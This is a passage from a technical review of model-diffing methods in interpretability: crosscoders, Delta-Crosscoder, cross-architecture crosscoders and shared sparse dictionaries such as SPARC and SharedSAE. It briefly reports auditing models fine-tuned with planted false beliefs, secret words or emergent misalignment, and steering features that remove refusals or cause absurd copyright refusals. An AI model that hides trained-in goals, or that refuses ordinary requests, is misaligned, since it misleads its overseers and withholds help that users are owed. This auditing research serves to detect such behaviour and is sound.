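BatchTopK has its own bias towards features that help reconstruct both models. Minder and colleagues give an example in which a shared feature lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2, and is selected over a model-specific feature that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model. They also tried selecting active features separately for each model. This produced more chat-only features but also more decoupling, and the number of features that passed the tests did not increase.

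The bias is worst when fine-tuning changes very little. Suppose the two models' vectors have projections of 10 and 10.5 along some direction. A crosscoder that reconstructs both as 10 misses the whole difference, but its squared error is only 0.25 out of about 110, so it has little reason to spend a feature on it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore make the difference a training target in its own right. Their version adds a loss of the form

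$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|(\mathbf{x}^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i\in N} f_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} - \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}})\Big\|^2$$

where "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model and $N$ is the set of features reserved for differences. This set makes up 80 per cent of the dictionary. The remaining 20 per cent are for shared structure, and more of them can be active at once, but they can't contribute to the loss above. In the example, the target is now 0.5, and missing it means missing everything.

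Kassem and colleagues also choose text that brings out the difference between the models. They give 100,000 prompts to the base model and another 100,000 to the fine-tuned one, then run both models on all the answers. This text makes up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. By default, the rest includes some of the fine-tuning data, although leaving it out reportedly made no qualitative difference.

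They tested the method on 10 models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word, or emergent misalignment. For each model, they took the three reserved features with the highest relative decoder norms and examined the text that activated them and the effect of steering with them. The method found a relevant feature in all 10 models. A crosscoder with designated shared features, a design from Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, found one in 6. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found one in 4 or 5, depending on the setting and on which of the paper's two conflicting counts is right.

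Steering with these features often changed the base model too. One base model normally denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed after positive steering. Features for emergent misalignment made base models give harmful answers. So the later layers of the base models already responded to these directions, even though the crosscoder had assigned the features to the fine-tuned models.

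The weakest result was for subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The feature responded to such numbers and to words about cats, but steering with the feature had small and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. An AI agent that repeatedly questioned the model, without using a dictionary, identified the preference better and did about equally well on the other behaviours.

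To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues trained the crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned decoder's share of the total length stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for all the reserved features, so the method found no spurious difference. But this is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero on every token. A benign fine-tune, like the one Vetter and colleagues used, would be a better control. The reported false-positive rate of zero is also misleading, because it counts the fine-tuned models in which the method found nothing relevant, which measures missed discoveries rather than false ones.

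The method section doesn't specify any input scaling, which is a particular concern here. If fine-tuning makes all activation vectors 5 per cent longer, the two models' activations will differ on every token, by a length of 5 for a vector of length 100. The shared features can't account for this in the difference loss, so the reserved features must. Features meant for specific changes would then also represent general drift. Scaling the inputs would remove this uniform difference.

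### Crosscoders for different architectures

Unrelated models usually split text into different tokens, a problem that doesn't arise when comparing a base model with its fine-tune. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align the tokens before training. At each position, they compare the text of the next token in each model. If the texts differ, they add tokens to the shorter side until both sides cover the same text. For example, if one model has a single token for "1989" and the other has "198" and "9", they pair the first model's vector at "1989" with the second model's vector at "9". The second model has processed the whole number by "9", so that vector can represent all of it. The procedure drops the vector at "198", so it misses any feature active only there.

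In tests on 1,000 texts with the main study's two pairs of models, the procedure aligned 99.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and 99.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Qwen3-8B. Most failures involved chat text with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks or emoji.

Jiralerspong and Bricken scale each model's vectors to a median norm of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_A + n_B}{2}}$$

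where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of entries in the two models' vectors. This gives 64 for Llama and Qwen, which both have 4,096 entries, and about 59 for GPT-OSS, with 2,880, and DeepSeek, with 4,096. Equal decoder lengths then mean that a feature contributes the same fraction of a typical vector in both models. During training, they ignore any vector more than twice as long as the median for its batch. Qwen's first token often exceeded that limit, with norms up to ten times the median. The crosscoder therefore never learns to reconstruct such tokens.

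Their crosscoder reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 features for each model and shares the rest. These exclusive features can read and reconstruct only their own model's vectors. The design fixes their decoders for the other model at zero, so their relative decoder norms can't show whether what they represent is specific to one model. The design also fixes the number of exclusive features in advance, so even two identical models would be assigned 13,108 of them.

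Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity by steering. They train a linear map from one model's activation vectors to the other's and use it to translate a feature's decoder direction. They steer each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rates the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. Among interpretable features with clear steering effects, those from the dedicated sets scored 5, the maximum, more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder. These standard features were not very one-sided. On average, the decoders of those favouring Llama were about eight times as long for Llama as for Qwen, and the decoders of those favouring Qwen were about five times as long for Qwen as for Llama. A high score is only indirect evidence of exclusivity, because steering can also fail to transfer if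 the linear map is poor or the steering strength is wrong for the second model.

In synthetic data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, the dedicated design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially with small dictionaries. But it usually also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive, or produced exclusive features that matched no concept. On Llama and Qwen, both designs explained 81.7 per cent of the variance, so the partition didn't harm reconstruction.

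Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested the shared features. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and translated it into Qwen's space using the decoders of the shared features most similar to it. Steering Qwen with the translated direction made it sycophantic in much the same way.

The exclusive features included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Positive steering made the model's answer about Tiananmen Square read like propaganda, and negative steering replaced its usual refusal with a more truthful answer. Steering Llama with the translated feature had almost no effect. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and GPT-OSS had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the GPT-OSS feature stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly made up the text. Strengthening it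 made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds.

These examples came from a long search, and most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed and the size of the exclusive sets. The broad feature for Communist Party alignment appeared in all five crosscoders trained on Llama and Qwen, the one for American exceptionalism appeared in four, and narrower ones on topics such as Taiwan appeared in two or three. If a crosscoder doesn't find an exclusive feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the two models agree.

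The design can also work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tune, according to early experiments by Jiralerspong and Bricken. Decoupling may be one reason, since a pair of exclusive features, one for each model, can represent a shared concept as well as one shared feature can. Even a correct exclusive feature doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may have learned the Communist Party's positions but represent them in a way that no single direction matches.

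## One dictionary shared by models of different families

In a shared dictionary, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models use the same numbered features. If feature 300 responds to French in one model, it should respond to French in the others too, with a separate activation in each. Each feature would then need only one label, and nobody would have to match features across models afterwards. In principle, the separate activations can also show that one model responded more strongly than another to a particular sentence. A crosscoder can't show this because it assigns each feature one activation per token for all its models.

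Separate encoders produce this correspondence only if training forces them to. Existing methods differ in how they enforce it and in how they treat the size of the activations.

### Choosing which features are active

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) trains one dictionary of 6,144 features on three vision models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard image classifier. For each batch of images, the training procedure picks one model at random. That model's encoder and TopK rule produce a list of feature activations, from which all three decoders reconstruct their own model's vectors. The loss therefore penalises an encoder whose activations suit only its own model. To remove differences in scale between the models, Thasarathan and colleagues standardise each model's vectors with a mean and standard deviation measured on 1,000 samples.

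This method does not directly make two models select the same features for the same image. When a feature fired in one model, it also fired in both of the others only about 27 to 34 per cent of the time.

*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes all the models use the same features for each input. It adds up each feature's pre-activations across the models and selects the $k$ features with the largest totals. Each model keeps its own activation for each selected feature, so researchers can compare how strongly the models activate it. The activation is still zero if that model's own pre-activation is negative. An extra loss term trains each model's activations to reconstruct the other models' vectors too.

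They tested the method on DINOv2 and on CLIP's image and text encoders. For each feature in each model, they counted the labels on the 50 images that activated it most, then compared the counts between models with a version of Jaccard overlap. The average overlap was 0.80, compared with 0.26 when each model applied TopK separately and 0.22 for a Universal SAE. Joint selection without the extra loss term gave 0.73, so joint selection accounts for most of the gain. But it also restricts which images can be counted, because a feature can be active in one model only on images where the rule selected it for all the models. The overlap therefore doesn't show that the models would have selected the same feature independently.

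In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models and trained each model to select features on its own. The table compares the three methods. Its entry for SPARC's inputs follows Ognev and colleagues' description.

| | Universal SAE | SPARC | SharedSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Standardised for each model | Each vector scaled to length 1 | Raw |
| Who selects the features in training | One random model | All models, by summing raw pre-activations | All models, by summing normalised votes, or one random model |
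| Activations sent to another model's decoder | Unchanged | Unchanged | Rescaled to the other model's size |

### SharedSAE step by step

One training step works as follows:

1. **Align the text.** Ognev and colleagues extend Jiralerspong and Bricken's token alignment from two models to any number, again taking each model's activation vector at the last token of its matching window of text. In 93 per cent of cases, every window was a single token.
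2. **Encode.** Each model's encoder computes a pre-activation for every feature in the dictionary, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. The result is a list of candidate activations, $\mathbf{a}^m$ for model $m$.
3. **Vote.** Divide each model's list by its norm and add the lists together.
4. **Select.** Keep the $k$ features with the largest totals. This joint TopK gives all the models the same set $I$:

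$$I = \text{TopK}_k\left(\sum_m \frac{\mathbf{a}^m}{\|\mathbf{a}^m\|}\right)$$

5. **Let one model select alone.** On half the steps, a randomly chosen model's own $k$ largest activations replace the joint selection, and all the models have to use that set.
6. **Reconstruct.** Each decoder reconstructs its own model's vector from that model's activations, and again from every other model's activations after rescaling.

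The division in the third step affects only the selection. Each model's selected activations keep their original sizes, unlike with per-token input normalisation.

### A vote between two models

In this invented example, the rule keeps two features, and B's activations are about 1,000 times as large as A's. A's list of candidate activations has a norm of 5, and B's has a norm of 5,000. This gap is realistic because the typical vector lengths in the four models Ognev and colleagues used differ by three orders of magnitude.

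| Feature | A | B | Raw total | A, normalised | B, normalised | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 4 | 1,800 | 1,804 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Food | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Questions | 0 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Law | 1.8 | 4,000 | 4,001.8 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The raw totals select law and questions, B's two strongest features. A has no influence on the result and loses its own strongest feature, French. Its activation for questions is zero, so A has to reconstruct its vector from law alone, which is weak in A. The normalised totals select French and law, which are active in both models and include the strongest feature of each.

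### Decoding one model's activations into another

After the normalised vote, A's activations for French and law are 4 and 1.8, and B's are 1,800 and 4,000. B's decoder can't do much with a 4 and a 1.8. Before passing A's activations to B's decoder, SharedSAE therefore multiplies them by the ratio of the two models' norms:

$$\mathbf{z}^{A\to B} = \frac{\|\mathbf{z}^B\|}{\|\mathbf{z}^A\|}\,\mathbf{z}^A$$

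Here $\mathbf{z}$ is a model's list of pre-activations. If the example has no negative pre-activations, the ratio is 1,000, and A's activations become 4,000 and 1,800. These have the right overall size for B but keep A's proportions, so the reconstruction has too much French and too little law. Training can lower this part of the loss only by making the models agree on the proportions.

The ratio depends on B's response to the same token, so someone who runs only model A can't compute it. Ognev and colleagues also tried one learned scale factor per model, which doesn't have this limitation.

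The rescaling happens only inside the loss, so the activations that users see stay in each model's own units. Activations of 4 in A and 1,800 in B therefore don't mean that B represents French more strongly. A shared dictionary identifies which features correspond but not how to convert their activations. To compare how heavily models use a feature, Ognev and colleagues divide its total activation over a corpus by the model's total for all features. On the single token in the example, French is stronger in A by this measure, with 69 per cent of the model's total after selection (4 out of 5.8), compared with 31 per cent in B (1,800 out of 5,800).

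The usual crosscoder measure, the ratio of decoder lengths, is no help here because every decoder direction has length 1.

### What each component contributes

Ognev and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time in an earlier version of the experiment, which used 800,000 aligned text positions instead of 4 million and kept 256 features per token instead of 128. They didn't repeat these tests on the final version, so the differences between results matter more than the exact values.

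Gemma accounted for 93 per cent of the raw vote, and Llama and OLMo for almost none. Dividing each model's inputs by their root mean square overcorrected, leaving Gemma with 7 per cent and Llama with 40 per cent, because inputs of equal length can still produce encoder outputs of different sizes. Normalising the votes brought Gemma's share to 25 per cent.

These large shifts had little effect on reconstruction. The average FVE, as a share of that achieved by a dedicated SAE for each model, was 91.9 per cent with raw votes, 92.5 per cent with calibrated inputs and 93.0 per cent with normalised votes. A single model can therefore determine nearly all the features chosen in a shared dictionary with little effect on the average reconstruction score, so it is worth checking the vote shares directly when training one.

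Letting one model select features alone during training greatly improved reconstruction when a model later had to work without the others. When Gemma selected its own features, its FVE was 0.727 with this step and 0.155 without it.

Rescaling mattered most for reconstructing one model's vectors from another's activations. The FVE of this cross-model reconstruction was 0.602 with the per-token ratio computed using the target model, 0.545 with a learned scale per model, and about $-42$ with no rescaling. An FVE of $-42$ means the squared error was about 43 times the variance of the target's vectors.

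Removing the cross-model reconstruction from the loss lowered the cross-model FVE to 0.042, but the typical correlation between the models' activations fell only from 0.87 to 0.70. Much of the correlation must therefore come from the shared selection of features.

### Reconstruction and correlation

The main experiment used four base models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Ognev and colleagues took activations from each one at about 85 per cent of its depth, on English educational web pages. The dictionary had 32,768 features, with 128 active per token. For comparison, they trained a dedicated TopK SAE on each model, as well as SPARC and a Universal SAE on the same data.

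The table gives the average FVE over the four models and the median correlation between a feature's activations in different models. "Joint" means that all the models select features together, and "alone" means that each model selects its own. For the dedicated SAEs, the correlation is between each feature and its best match in another model's SAE.

| | FVE, joint | FVE, alone | Correlation, joint | Correlation, alone |
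|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | – | 0.831 | – | 0.428 |
| SharedSAE | 0.799 | 0.803 | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| SPARC | 0.732 | 0.613 | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | – | 0.760 | – | 0.000 |

SharedSAE reaches 96.6 per cent of the dedicated SAEs' FVE when each model selects alone. Its reconstructions also preserve most of the models' behaviour. When Ognev and colleagues replaced the real vectors with reconstructions, SharedSAE avoided 95.7 per cent of the damage that a constant mean vector causes, and the dedicated SAEs avoided 96.3 per cent. The gap is wider for KL divergence from the original predictions, which was 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs.

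SPARC has the highest correlation under joint selection, but this is partly by construction, because the shared rule selects each feature at the same tokens in every model. SPARC's lead disappears when features are selected separately for each model.

The median of zero makes SPARC look worse than it is, though. On a typical token, 49 of the 128 selected features were the same in all four models, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. Gemma only ever used 7,719 of the dictionary's features, while OLMo used 31,097. For pairs of models that included Gemma, the comparison therefore covered only a small, heavily used set of features, and the median correlation was 0.74 to 0.77. For the other pairs, it covered up to 31,000 features, most of which fired rarely, and the median was zero. Differences in training time may also have affected the results, because the SPARC dictionary in the correlation test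 was trained for only 8 passes over the data, the Universal SAE for 32, and SharedSAE for about 60.

SharedSAE scored 0.785 and the matched dedicated SAEs scored 0.428, which is the main evidence that training a shared dictionary works better than matching features afterwards. The matching favoured the dedicated SAEs, since several features could share a partner, but their score is still low compared with the 0.74 that Wang and colleagues found for Pythia and Mamba using L1 SAEs. The dedicated SAEs use TopK and were trained on only 3.9 million distinct text positions, about as few as the smallest samples in the study by Ghosh and colleagues, so many of their features may not be reproducible. Better baseline SAEs might narrow the gap. Even so, two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds had a median correlation of 0.770, slightly below SharedSAE's result across models.

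These correlations include the tokens where a feature is zero, so they could mostly reflect agreement about when the feature fires. Ognev and colleagues compared activation sizes on tokens where both models' features were active, but they dropped the analysis and say only that it added nothing to the correlation.

Another of their tests is more informative about strength. It counts how many of the 50 tokens with a feature's highest activations are the same in two models. With each model selecting alone, the median was 31.5 for SharedSAE and 13.5 for matched dedicated SAEs. Most of the well-correlated features fire on hundreds or thousands of the 300,000 positions in the test, so an overlap this large requires the models to agree on which activations are strongest. It doesn't show that they agree on how much stronger one activation is than another.

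The agreement holds up on other text. On Wikipedia, which played no part in training the dictionary, the median correlation was 0.72.

### Labels and causal effects

If a feature responds to the same concept in every model, a label written for one model should fit the others. Ognev and colleagues tested this on 100 features with labels written by a language model. An automated evaluation scored, among other things, how clear each label was and whether intervening on the feature changed the behaviour the label describes (faithfulness).

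Only 17 per cent of the labels had a clarity of at least 0.9 in one or more models. The clarity of these labels averaged 0.85 across all four models, including the ones where they had qualified. So a label that is clear in one model is usually clear in the others, but most features didn't get a clear label. This shortage comes more from automatic labelling than from sharing a dictionary, since only 4 to 10 per cent of the labels for the dedicated SAEs reached 0.9 in their own model.

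In another test, the researchers labelled 90 features separately for each model, without seeing the labels for the others. For 88 of the features, all four labels described the same concept. The researchers had chosen most of the candidate features partly because their activations were highly correlated across models, so the rate of agreement for the whole dictionary is probably lower.

Features' causal effects are less consistent across models. Across features, the correlation between two models' scores averaged about 0.93 for clarity but 0.37 for faithfulness. Ognev and colleagues also added each feature's decoder direction to the activation vectors and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. For the typical feature, two models shared 19 per cent of these tokens, compared with none for mismatched features. This overlap understates the agreement, because models can express the same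 concept in different words. For example, a feature for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the Chinese equivalent in Qwen.

Steering strengths can be compared across models because the unit was the median of the feature's 20 highest activations in each model, which removes the difference in scale. Averaged over 12 features, adding one unit raised the share of texts that expressed the concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Two units raised it by 30 to 42 points but made the text less coherent. Random features at the same strength changed the share by at most 4 points. The three models with activation vectors of the same width responded almost identically. Features for broad topics, such as geology or religion, steered well, but features that detect particular tokens, such as month names, never did.

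A matching label is good evidence that a feature responds to the same text in two models, but weaker evidence that the models use it in the same way.

### Attaching a new model

A shared dictionary would save the most work if new models could be added without changing the existing features. Ognev and colleagues freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and train a new encoder and decoder for the new model. The original models jointly determine which features are active on half the training steps, and the new model alone determines them on the other half.

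They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and then attached the one left out. When the attached models selected features alone, they reached on average 98 per cent of the FVE of their dedicated SAEs. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.785 with those of the original models, the same as when all four were trained together.

The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, which uses a different kind of attention in three-quarters of its layers. Its FVE was 0.779, or 97 per cent of the dedicated SAE's. Without the steps on which the new model selects alone, the FVE was only 0.349. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a different developer, and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B did slightly better than their dedicated SAEs, so those SAEs can't have been a true upper limit.

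*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) saves compute by not training an encoder and decoder for the new model. It starts from one labelled SAE, taken from Gemma Scope, and runs the same texts through that SAE's model and the new one. For each text, it records the highest value of every SAE feature and of every entry in the new model's activation vector. Taking the maximum over the whole text means the two models' tokens don't have to line up. It then fits a linear map, constrained to be a rotation or reflection, between the two sets of values.

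With this map, someone can choose a labelled concept, such as chess, and find the corresponding neurons or directions in the new model. Puri and colleagues used it to search and steer models from the Llama family. The map is less suitable for comparing activation strength, because they scale each text's values to length 1 before fitting, which discards the overall size.

Ognev and colleagues tested a variation on their own dictionary. They mapped the new model's vectors linearly into Qwen3's space, used Qwen3's encoder and decoder, and mapped the reconstruction back. The table shows the results for two new models, with FVE given as a share of the dedicated SAE's FVE.

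| | Correlation, linear map | Correlation, new encoder and decoder | FVE, linear map | FVE, new encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.722 | 0.785 | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.757 | 0.784 | 67% | 97% |

The linear map loses nearly a third of the FVE but little of the correlation. It may be good enough for a first look at which concepts are active in a new model, but measuring how much those features contribute to the model's vectors requires the better reconstruction.

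A linear map can also convert one model's vectors directly into another's, without using features. In a test with a less fully trained dictionary, the direct map reached a cross-model FVE of 0.610, compared with 0.726 for the shared features. The shared features had the advantage of using the target model's norm. If using a learned scale instead lowered their score by as much as it did in the ablation, they would score about 0.67, still higher than the direct map.

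### Concepts that only one model has

Like a BatchTopK crosscoder, a shared dictionary favours features that help reconstruct every model, so it is poorly suited to finding concepts that only one model represents. Ognev and colleagues searched for such concepts in a sample of 20,000 tokens, where 1,397 features appeared to belong to a single model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of these still did, and many of the others turned out to be shared. The researchers then examined the least correlated of the single-model features without TopK selection and found 24 that responded in only one model, 21 of them in Gemma.

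This doesn't mean that the four models have almost identical concepts, because the dictionary may leave out a concept found in only one of them. That concept would then appear only as reconstruction error. The measures of balance are also easy to overinterpret. The dictionary scored about 3.9 out of 4 on two measures of how many models use a typical feature, but randomly pairing equally common features gave 3.65 and 3.43.

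Freezing the dictionary makes this problem worse for new models, because an attached model can't add features. For example, the instruction-tuned Llama was tested on web pages, but instruction tuning mainly changes how a model behaves in conversation. The dictionary could reconstruct the tuned model's activations perfectly on those pages and still have no feature for refusing a request.

None of the studies described here trained such a dictionary on much larger language models, on chat text or on languages other than English. In the earlier version of the experiment, reading activations at half the models' depth raised the cross-model FVE from 0.602 to 0.652, so the degree of sharing measured at one depth doesn't describe the whole model.
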